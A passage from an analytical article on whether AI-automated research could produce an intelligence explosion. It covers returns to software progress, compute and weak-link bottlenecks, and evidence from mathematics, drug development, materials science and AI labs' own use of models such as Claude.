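Tadepalli calculates the usual ratio for efficiency, using the cost of running models where he can. He averages four estimates of progress, including the very low one based on Gundlach and colleagues' work, and gets 1.33 doublings a year. Staff at the leading laboratories have grown by 1.24 doublings a year, so the ratio is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

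For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. He uses the time people take on METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The resulting ratio, which again has to be above 1, is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

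Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both ratios were above 1 in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, only the efficiency ratio fell short. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from noisy historical data. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the growth rate of efficiency. None of the fifth with the slowest growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

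The evidence that the capability ratio is comfortably high is weak. Tadepalli's estimate of how much research work consists of long tasks depends on 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. If months-long projects make up more of research than estimated, each doubling of the horizon would automate less of it.

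Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### When experiments need computing power too

AI researchers can judge most ideas only by training models and seeing what happens, and each experiment uses chips. If AI takes over the research while the stock of chips stays the same, the amount of thinking grows but the computing power available for experiments does not.

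Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate of r that includes both computing power and staff. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year after 2022, or 1.88 doublings, while its staff grew by 1.23 doublings a year. They judged from the company's budget that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of its research spending and people for one-third. Weighting the two growth rates by these shares gives 1.66 doublings of research effort a year. Efficiency improved by about 1.59 doublings a year, and dividing this by the growth in research effort gives an r of about 0.96.

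This value would be right if people and chips kept growing together. If the number of AI researchers doubles but the supply of chips doesn't, research effort grows only about a third as much as it would if both doubled. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three. The central value for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the value based on OpenAI's inputs to 0.32. Only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1.

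The division by three depends on how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run or designing each one more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a company increases the computing power it uses per researcher when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power. σ is above 1 if the company can easily replace people with chips, and close to zero if it needs the two in nearly fixed proportions.

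Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion would require when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips:

| Substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | r is above 1 |
| Intermediate (σ equal to 1) | r multiplied by the researchers' share of effort is above 1 |
| Hard (σ below 1) | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

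Ho and Whitfill's division by three belongs to the middle row. Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the last row fairly implausible. It is so demanding that if it held, even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion. By their analysis, an explosion driven by software alone is possible if substitution is easy but unlikely if it is hard.

Hard substitution would still leave room for a large speed-up before the shortage of chips stopped it. Davidson gives an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeds up software progress about 30-fold. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If thinking and computing power start with equal weight in the equation, unlimited thinking raises research effort by at most these amounts:

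| σ | Largest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |

Davidson's example corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. At that value, progress could not accelerate forever, but it could easily become ten times as fast. At 0.5, a vast AI workforce would achieve little more than would be achieved by doubling the number of both researchers and chips.

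### Why the same data give opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from 2014 to 2024 on four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek), covering each company's staff numbers, wages, training compute and the price it probably paid for computing power. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. How much the companies changed their mix of the two in response should show how easily they can replace one with the other.

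In the main version, σ is 2.58, so substitution is easy. In another version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more large experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth of its old level relative to wages, and companies respond by using 30 times as much per researcher. This strong response to the lower price implies a σ of about 1.5.

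Suppose also that the largest training runs have become 100 times as big. An experiment near that size needs 100 times as much computing power at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. Each researcher has 30 times as much computing power, enough for only 30 percent as many of these experiments. Companies ran 70 percent fewer of them per researcher but still spent more in total, which suggests that they had no good alternative. Measured this way, σ is about 0.5.

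The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that the main version uses better data. But if that version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and it changed the result enormously.

Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use for research, so for the second version Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

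The main estimate of σ is also less secure than it looks. It stays above 1 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, or only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage figures. But it drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. That is not clearly different from 1, but it is on the side where substitution is hard rather than easy. The data consist of only 27 yearly observations from four companies, so results like these are a first attempt at measuring σ and should not change forecasts much.

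### Whether small experiments are enough

The disagreement is about whether researchers need to run experiments near the size of the largest models. If they don't, better software alone could relieve the shortage of chips. Forethought points out that algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability lets a company run twice as many experiments at that level. The number of AI researchers and the number of experiments would then both double whenever efficiency doubled, and the condition for an explosion would again be r above 1, however hard it is to substitute researchers and experiments for each other.

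A more efficient training method doesn't let a company run more experiments on the same chips if those experiments have to be as large as its best model's training run. The company would also use the method to improve its best model, so an experiment of that size would take as many chips as before.

Researchers can also learn about large models by extrapolating from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size were reliable guides, a company could run 1,000 times as many of them. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second version, but show that a fixed advantage of this kind raises the pace once without changing whether an explosion happens. To keep progress accelerating, researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments.

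Chan and colleagues see evidence on both sides of whether results from small experiments extrapolate to larger scales, and think further research could plausibly make such extrapolation more reliable. The transformer shows how small experiments can mislead. A team that compared it with older designs only in small training runs would have seen a modest improvement and might have moved on.

Even so, a team could have tested the transformer at several small sizes and noticed that its advantage was growing. Gundlach and colleagues did something similar when they extrapolated the benefits of past innovations to the largest models. Small experiments can therefore sometimes reveal an improvement that depends on scale. Improvements with no visible benefit until a model is very large are harder to find, and it isn't known how common these are.

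Chan and colleagues mention two other ways around the problem. AI researchers could focus on approaches that need less computing power, and they might find some algorithms by reasoning alone. Both are plausible, but companies with huge computing budgets have had little reason to try them, so the historical record is a poor guide to how well they would work.

### Whether today's systems have reached the threshold

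The estimates of r mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration while people still do much of the work. They measure AI models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

They calculate that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9 percent per point make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4 times for gains of 15 percent.

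This is compatible with an r above 1, because the feedback loop is weaker while people remain essential to the research. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect of each point has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They call the calculation rough. It relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could be wrong in either direction.

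### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical data. They propose controlled experiments instead.

Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better training data by training old and new algorithms on both old and new data and seeing which change made more difference. If better data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion somewhat less likely, although AI systems might improve the data too, by filtering it or creating new problems to learn from.

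Another experiment would randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover. If researchers with a tenth of the usual budget made nearly as much progress, a shortage of chips would matter less than Whitfill and Wu's second version implies. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most computing power to the people and projects they think most promising. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

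The third proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' retraining study comes close to this. Its main finding, that most past gains in efficiency depended on scale, is a reason to take the shortage of computing power seriously. But the study covered innovations that researchers had already adopted, so it can't show how many good ideas they rejected after a disappointing small test.

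Only a few companies could run these experiments at the scale of the largest models, because testing an algorithm at that scale takes as much computing power as training one of those models. A commenter on a forum copy of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and preferred to study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as the amount of data that AI systems need to learn. That would help predict when AI could do the research, but it would not show whether progress would accelerate afterwards.

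Some of the missing information already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report such figures. Data on algorithmic improvement would be especially valuable, since Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in his model.

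A trial with human researchers might vary the computing power per person by a factor of ten or so. A fully automated company could have thousands of times as many researchers per chip as any company has now, and σ may be very different there. Trammell's proposed test with increasingly large teams of AI agents could come closer to those conditions. An experimenter could run it on a fixed number of chips, then repeat it with more. If the largest team did no better than the smallest until it got more chips, computing power would be the limit. If larger teams kept doing better on the original chips, and their discoveries also worked in much larger models, the case for an explosion would be considerably stronger.

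## How far research steps that AI cannot speed up hold back the rest

A shortage of computing power for experiments is one example of a wider problem. Most research combines work that AI could do very quickly with work that it can't, such as growing cells, building equipment or following patients for two years. Forecasters disagree about how much of research is slow work and how long that work will stay slow.

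Amdahl's law, which caps the gain from adding researchers to a project with sequential steps, applies here too. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Making half of a project ten times as fast makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast, and however much faster that half becomes, the whole project can't become more than twice as fast.

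### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones extends this idea in the 2025 paper where he sets the tenfold bar for transformative AI. He treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, preparing samples and analysing data. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do some of them. A laboratory uses a machine wherever it gets more done per dollar than a person would. Jones counts microscopes and particle accelerators as machines, along with AI.

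The effect of better AI then depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the least productive tasks limit the whole. Jones measures this last quantity with a parameter θ (theta), which sets how the tasks combine. Imagine two equally important tasks that each start with an output of 1, and suppose AI multiplies the output of one of them by a million:

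| θ | How the tasks combine | Combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary (arithmetic) average | About 500,000 |
| 0 | Geometric average | 1,000 |
| −1 | Harmonic average | About 2 |
| Minus infinity | The smaller of the two | 1 |

Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1. The tasks then behave like the stages of a project, whose times add up.

Jones also lets a laboratory move its budget between tasks, which Amdahl's law leaves out. Wages make up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so in his main examples machines account for the remaining third. Suppose θ is −1 and machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Those tasks took a third of the project's time, so eliminating that time makes the project 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also use the money it spent on those tasks to hire 1.5 times as many people for the others,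 which makes them 1.5 times as fast. Progress is then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

Even this is optimistic, because much of the non-wage spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI could do only half of the tasks that machines do now, unlimited ability at that half would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

To achieve more, AI has to take over tasks from people. If people still do a share h of the tasks they do today, the largest possible increase in the rate of progress is:

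1 / (⅔ × h)²

The table shows this limit and how much machines would have to improve for a tenfold increase. The last column is based on Jones's assumption that machines already do half of all research tasks.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Progress with unlimited ability | Improvement in machines needed for tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | Impossible |
| 25% | 4 times | Impossible |
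| 50% | 9 times | Impossible |
| 60% | 14 times | Roughly 100-fold |
| 80% | 56 times | Roughly 10-fold |
| 90% | 225 times | About 6-fold |
| All | No limit | About 4-fold |

A tenfold increase becomes possible once AI does about 53 percent of the tasks people do today. Past that point, the capability it needs falls quickly as it takes over more tasks. Jones therefore thinks the range of tasks AI can do matters more than brilliance at a few. Amodei's millions of AI geniuses would not be transformative by Jones's standard if more than half of today's human research tasks stayed beyond their reach.

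But automating more tasks is not enough by itself. With these numbers, machines are four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they already do. If they took over the remaining tasks with the same advantage, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

The calculation also assumes that a laboratory that spends 1.5 times as much on the remaining human tasks finishes them 1.5 times as fast. This is plausible for preparing samples but not for following patients over two years. If extra spending could not speed up the remaining tasks at all, the formula would lose its square. Unlimited ability at today's machine tasks would then make progress 1.5 times as fast, and a tenfold increase would require AI to take over 85 percent of human tasks. Jones's figures are therefore too optimistic for fields where the slow steps consist mainly of waiting.

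### How strong the bottlenecks are

These results are very sensitive to θ:

| θ | Progress with unlimited ability at today's machine tasks | Share of human tasks AI must take over for tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8 times | At least 68% |
| −1 | 2.25 times | At least 53% |
| −1/2 | 3.4 times | At least 30% |
| −1/4 | 7.6 times | At least 5% |

The best direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ appeared to be below zero in all of them and was about −1 in the median field. But the study compared teams with different members. A weak member can hold back a strong team, but we can't infer from this how much progress would speed up if a laboratory's machines improved a thousandfold. Jones acknowledges the difference, although he thinks the same method would work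 for machines.

He also points out that his computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, a task that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better than they used to. He argues that telescopes, microscopes and AlphaFold (an AI system that predicts protein structures) have likewise brought enormous gains at one task without transforming the pace of the wider field.

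This is good evidence that θ is below zero, but it can't show how far below. If matrix algebra had accounted for 5 percent of research spending in economics, making it free would have sped up progress by 11 percent at θ = −1 and by 29 percent at θ = −1/4. Nobody could tell these two speedups apart by looking at the history of economics, but the amount of automation needed for a tenfold increase differs about tenfold between the two values of θ.

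Jones proposes measuring θ with AI benchmarks instead. PaperBench, for example, divides the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system in the original 2025 results managed 21 percent of the replication work, and today's systems would probably do much better. An experimenter could improve or worsen performance on some tasks and measure how much the final result changed.

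### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the production of all goods and services. They use "weak links" to mean essential tasks that limit total output however productive the other tasks become. They measure how strongly these tasks limit output with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here is between tasks instead of between researchers and chips. They set σ at 0.3, equivalent to a θ of about −2.3.

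They then ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they assume is a third of the economy. Output would rise by only 18 percent. The figure is so low partly because it assumes the rest of the economy stays exactly as it was. If the people and equipment that used to do the cognitive work moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by nearly 80 percent. An office worker can't become an electrician overnight, so the immediate gain would probably be closer to 18 percent.

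The history of computing provides some evidence that weak links hold back the rest. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to owners of computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have responded to its falling price by spending a larger share of their income on it.

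Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, with automation speeding up both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

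These results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950 by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

Speeding up the whole economy tenfold also requires overcoming what Benjamin Jones calls a double bottleneck. Slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields hold back the economy. If two equally important industries combine with θ = −1 and only one becomes ten times as productive, their combined productivity rises by a factor of 1.8. Similarly, a cure for heart disease does not protect anyone from dementia. This is a reason to doubt MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that rapid progress in some fields could make up for slow progress in others.

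Jones adds that a much smaller acceleration would still be enormously valuable. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

### Why the automated share need not stay fixed

Economists and AI researchers often agree that slow tasks, or "weak links", limit overall progress, but they disagree widely about how long those tasks will stay slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between their forecasts to how seriously economists take weak links. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about timing. It predicts economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than they assume.

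Jones and Tonetti's own historical estimates give this reply some support. They estimate that 87 percent of the growth in American business productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved as they did but never taken over another task. A calculation that fixes the share of automated tasks therefore leaves out the spread of machines to new tasks, which was the source of most of the benefit in the past.

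In Benjamin Jones's model, the limit on progress rises fourfold each time AI halves the number of tasks left to humans, from 2.25 times to 9, then 36, then 144. If AI halved them every two years, the limit would pass 10 times in less than three years.

The main difficulty is that the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti cite caring for a confused patient overnight and rewiring an old building. In their model, if 5 percent of tasks always needed people and no one moved to different work, infinite productivity at the other 95 percent would raise output only about 3.6-fold. Charles Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth can't accelerate greatly until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

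Researchers can also redesign their work to shorten or remove a slow step. Farmers still have to till the soil, but over the centuries they have replaced hand tools with ox-drawn ploughs and then with tractors. Similarly, an engineer can simulate a wing to check whether it will hold before building one. AI could speed up such redesigns by making simulations more accurate or by finding quick measurements that predict the results of slow ones.

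Researchers still have to check a new simulation or measurement against the real world, and that check may take as long as the step the new method replaces. But they may need to do it only once for a whole class of problems. New tools can also create new work for people. In her discussion of Benjamin Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that particle physicists still do a large share of the important tasks in their field, even though computers have transformed some other tasks.

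The balance between these effects probably varies greatly by field. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where the unexplained observations that lead to new theories are rare. They also find AI more useful for designing things than for deciding which questions to ask.

### Mathematics

Slow physical steps should matter least in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is reasoning. The largest test so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by a model it had not released. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of these problems and special cases of another 27 percent. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims some progress on about 9 percent.

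An average result needed as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. Even if most of the unchecked claims were wrong, this would be a very cheap way to look for proofs.

Checking the manuscripts has taken longer. About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned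 about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations.

At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the share of results with Lean proofs as about 42 percent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that no computer has checked.

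Even a perfect Lean proof shows only that a formal statement is true. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results.

OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, shows how such a gap can arise. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write and verify a formal version in Lean. Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the formal proof did not match the published paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but in a different way. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

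By Amdahl's law, if finding a proof takes 90 percent of the work and checking it takes 10 percent, an instant supply of proofs makes mathematics at most ten times as fast. To go beyond that, mathematicians have to automate the checking too, which is starting to happen. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents at the company Axiom Math finished translating the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean in November 2026. A large formal library makes it easier to check new results that build on it.

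The same month, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, which no person could read in full. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker within a day and said it had full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

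That leaves understanding as the slow step. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and used it. They think large numbers of unread proofs could do more harm than good, because the supply of human attention is small and fixed. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

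DeMillo and Lipton are right about mathematics as a body of human knowledge, but an AI can use a theorem in its next proof as long as the theorem is true and correctly stated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, though he is sure that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas would find some. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also recognises that both the understanding and the applications could be left to AI. Human attention might then no longer limit how fast mathematics advances, though it would still limit what people know about it.

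Most mathematicians do not work this way yet. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, but only 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Drug development

Drug developers spend most of their time on steps that AI can't do by thinking. In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a widely used breakdown of drug development by stage, in which the success rate is the share of projects that go on to the next stage.

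| Stage | Typical duration | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding compounds that act on a chosen target in the body | 1 year | 80% |
| Turning them into promising drug candidates | 1.5 years | 75% |
| Improving the best candidates | 2 years | 85% |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I trials, mainly for safety | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase II trials, for early signs that the drug works | 2.5 years | 34% |
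| Phase III trials, for proof in many patients | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |

The stages of drug development add up to 13.5 years. The first three, which make up drug discovery, take 4.5 years. If AI made them instant, development would be 1.5 times as fast but would still take 9 years. If AI also eliminated the safety tests in cells and animals, development would take 8 years.

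A later study by the American trade group BIO found that the path from first human trial to approval took an average of 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020. With that figure, instant discovery would save only 28 percent of the total time.

AI has already shortened the discovery stages in some projects. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to a candidate drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. That is about three years faster than is typical. The drug then spent nearly three more years in early human trials, the last of which had only 71 patients, and it still had to go through larger trials.

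AI could help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. With the success rates in the table, only about 12 percent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that, among drugs AI had helped to discover, 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. If those rates held and success rates in the later stages stayed the same, about 22 percent would reach the market. Companies would then get nearly twice as many new drugs from the same number of candidates, even if each trial took just as long.

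The Phase II rate is the more important of the two, but it is only slightly above the 34 percent in the table, and ten drugs are far too few to establish it. Many drugs fail in Phase II because their target matters little for the disease, and a better-designed molecule doesn't fix that. An AI that understood diseases well enough to pick better targets could make a much larger difference.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how far people can shorten the later stages. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so this step was already almost instant without modern AI. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Companies had overlapped stages they normally do in order, and governments had paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

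The approach would be much less effective for most drugs. Covid-19 spread so fast that a trial with 30,000 volunteers recorded enough infections to test a vaccine within months, and scientists had already spent years studying related viruses. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease must either wait for people to decline or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts it. AI might speed up the search for such a sign, but researchers would still have to follow some patients for years to confirm that the sign was reliable.

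Drug development is therefore likely to speed up unevenly. A particular treatment may take almost as long to develop as it does now, while the number of new treatments each year rises because fewer candidates fail and companies run more trials at once. Each additional trial needs money, doctors and volunteers, so a thousand times as many good ideas for drugs would not produce a thousand times as many drugs.

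### Materials and chips

Materials research also depends on experiments, but robots can do many of them. AI has already made it much easier to propose new materials. In 2023, Google DeepMind said its GNoME tool had found about 380,000 crystal structures that should be stable. Chemists then have to find out whether anyone can make them and whether they are useful.

The same year, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, an automated laboratory. Its robots mix powders and heat them in a furnace, software identifies the product from X-ray measurements, and an algorithm chooses another recipe if the first one fails. The researchers reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

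At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's stable structures. A thousand such laboratories would need less than four months. The limit on this step is therefore largely the cost of building laboratories. In a clinical trial, by contrast, patients need time to respond however much a company spends. An AI that could predict which structures were worth making would reduce the number of laboratories needed.

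However, automated experiments can produce wrong results. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, with colleagues, re-examined A-Lab's measurements and argued that it had not discovered any new materials. They believed the software had misread some of the X-ray data and mistaken known compounds for new ones. As in mathematics, careful checking became more important when results came faster.

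After a lab makes a few grams of a compound, an engineer who wants to use it in a battery still has to learn how to produce it by the tonne and show that the battery lasts for years. Accelerated tests help, but they can miss kinds of damage that appear only with age.

Chip manufacturing has a similar delay. A silicon wafer typically goes through more than a thousand steps in an advanced factory over about three months, so engineers who change the process may have to wait that long to see the effect on a finished chip. A new factory takes years to build. Because mistakes are slow and expensive to correct, chip designers test designs extensively in software before manufacturing anything.

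The industry nevertheless has one of the best long-run records of any technology. In Jones and Tonetti's data, productivity in the American computer and electronics industry grew by 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, compared with 1.7 percent for motor vehicles. Engineers worked on the next generations of chips while factories were still making the current one, and they learned a great deal from each wafer. Progress can therefore be fast despite slow physical steps when researchers can run many of them side by side. But the industry's research workforce grew by about 7 percent a year over its long-run record, and there is no precedent for a research workforce growing a thousandfold while the factories stay the same.

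## What AI-driven research has achieved so far

AI research involves no patients or cell cultures, so if AI can speed up research, the effect should show up early there. The companies that build AI systems say it already has, and report that AI does a growing share of the work, that their staff produce more, and that new models improve on old ones faster than before. Only the last of these would show directly that the pace of invention has risen. A company could hand most of its programming to AI and still improve its models no faster, if something other than programming limited its progress.

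### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads", which Chan and colleagues describe as completing work autonomously with only high-level human supervision. The estimated share rose from 1 percent or less in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the estimate depends on how accurately Claude can judge its own work.

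In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured this itself, and people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

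OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. But OpenAI didn't report the share itself, which may still be small if it started out tiny.

Claude's share of the work is hard to convert into a speedup. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 percent, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads work that nobody was waiting for.

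How much AI has achieved also depends on the kind of work. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring, so the test measures how well a model pursues a given goal, not whether it can choose a good one.

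To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and the answer from the best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the scores don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do, and the improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than either score.

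Anthropic has also let Claude run a whole research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

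Agents do worse when they have no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they fit Anthropic's own account, in which Claude matches skilled people at running a well-specified experiment and remains well behind them at choosing goals.

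### From more code to more research

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That rate had been flat for the company's first four years. Anthropic calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

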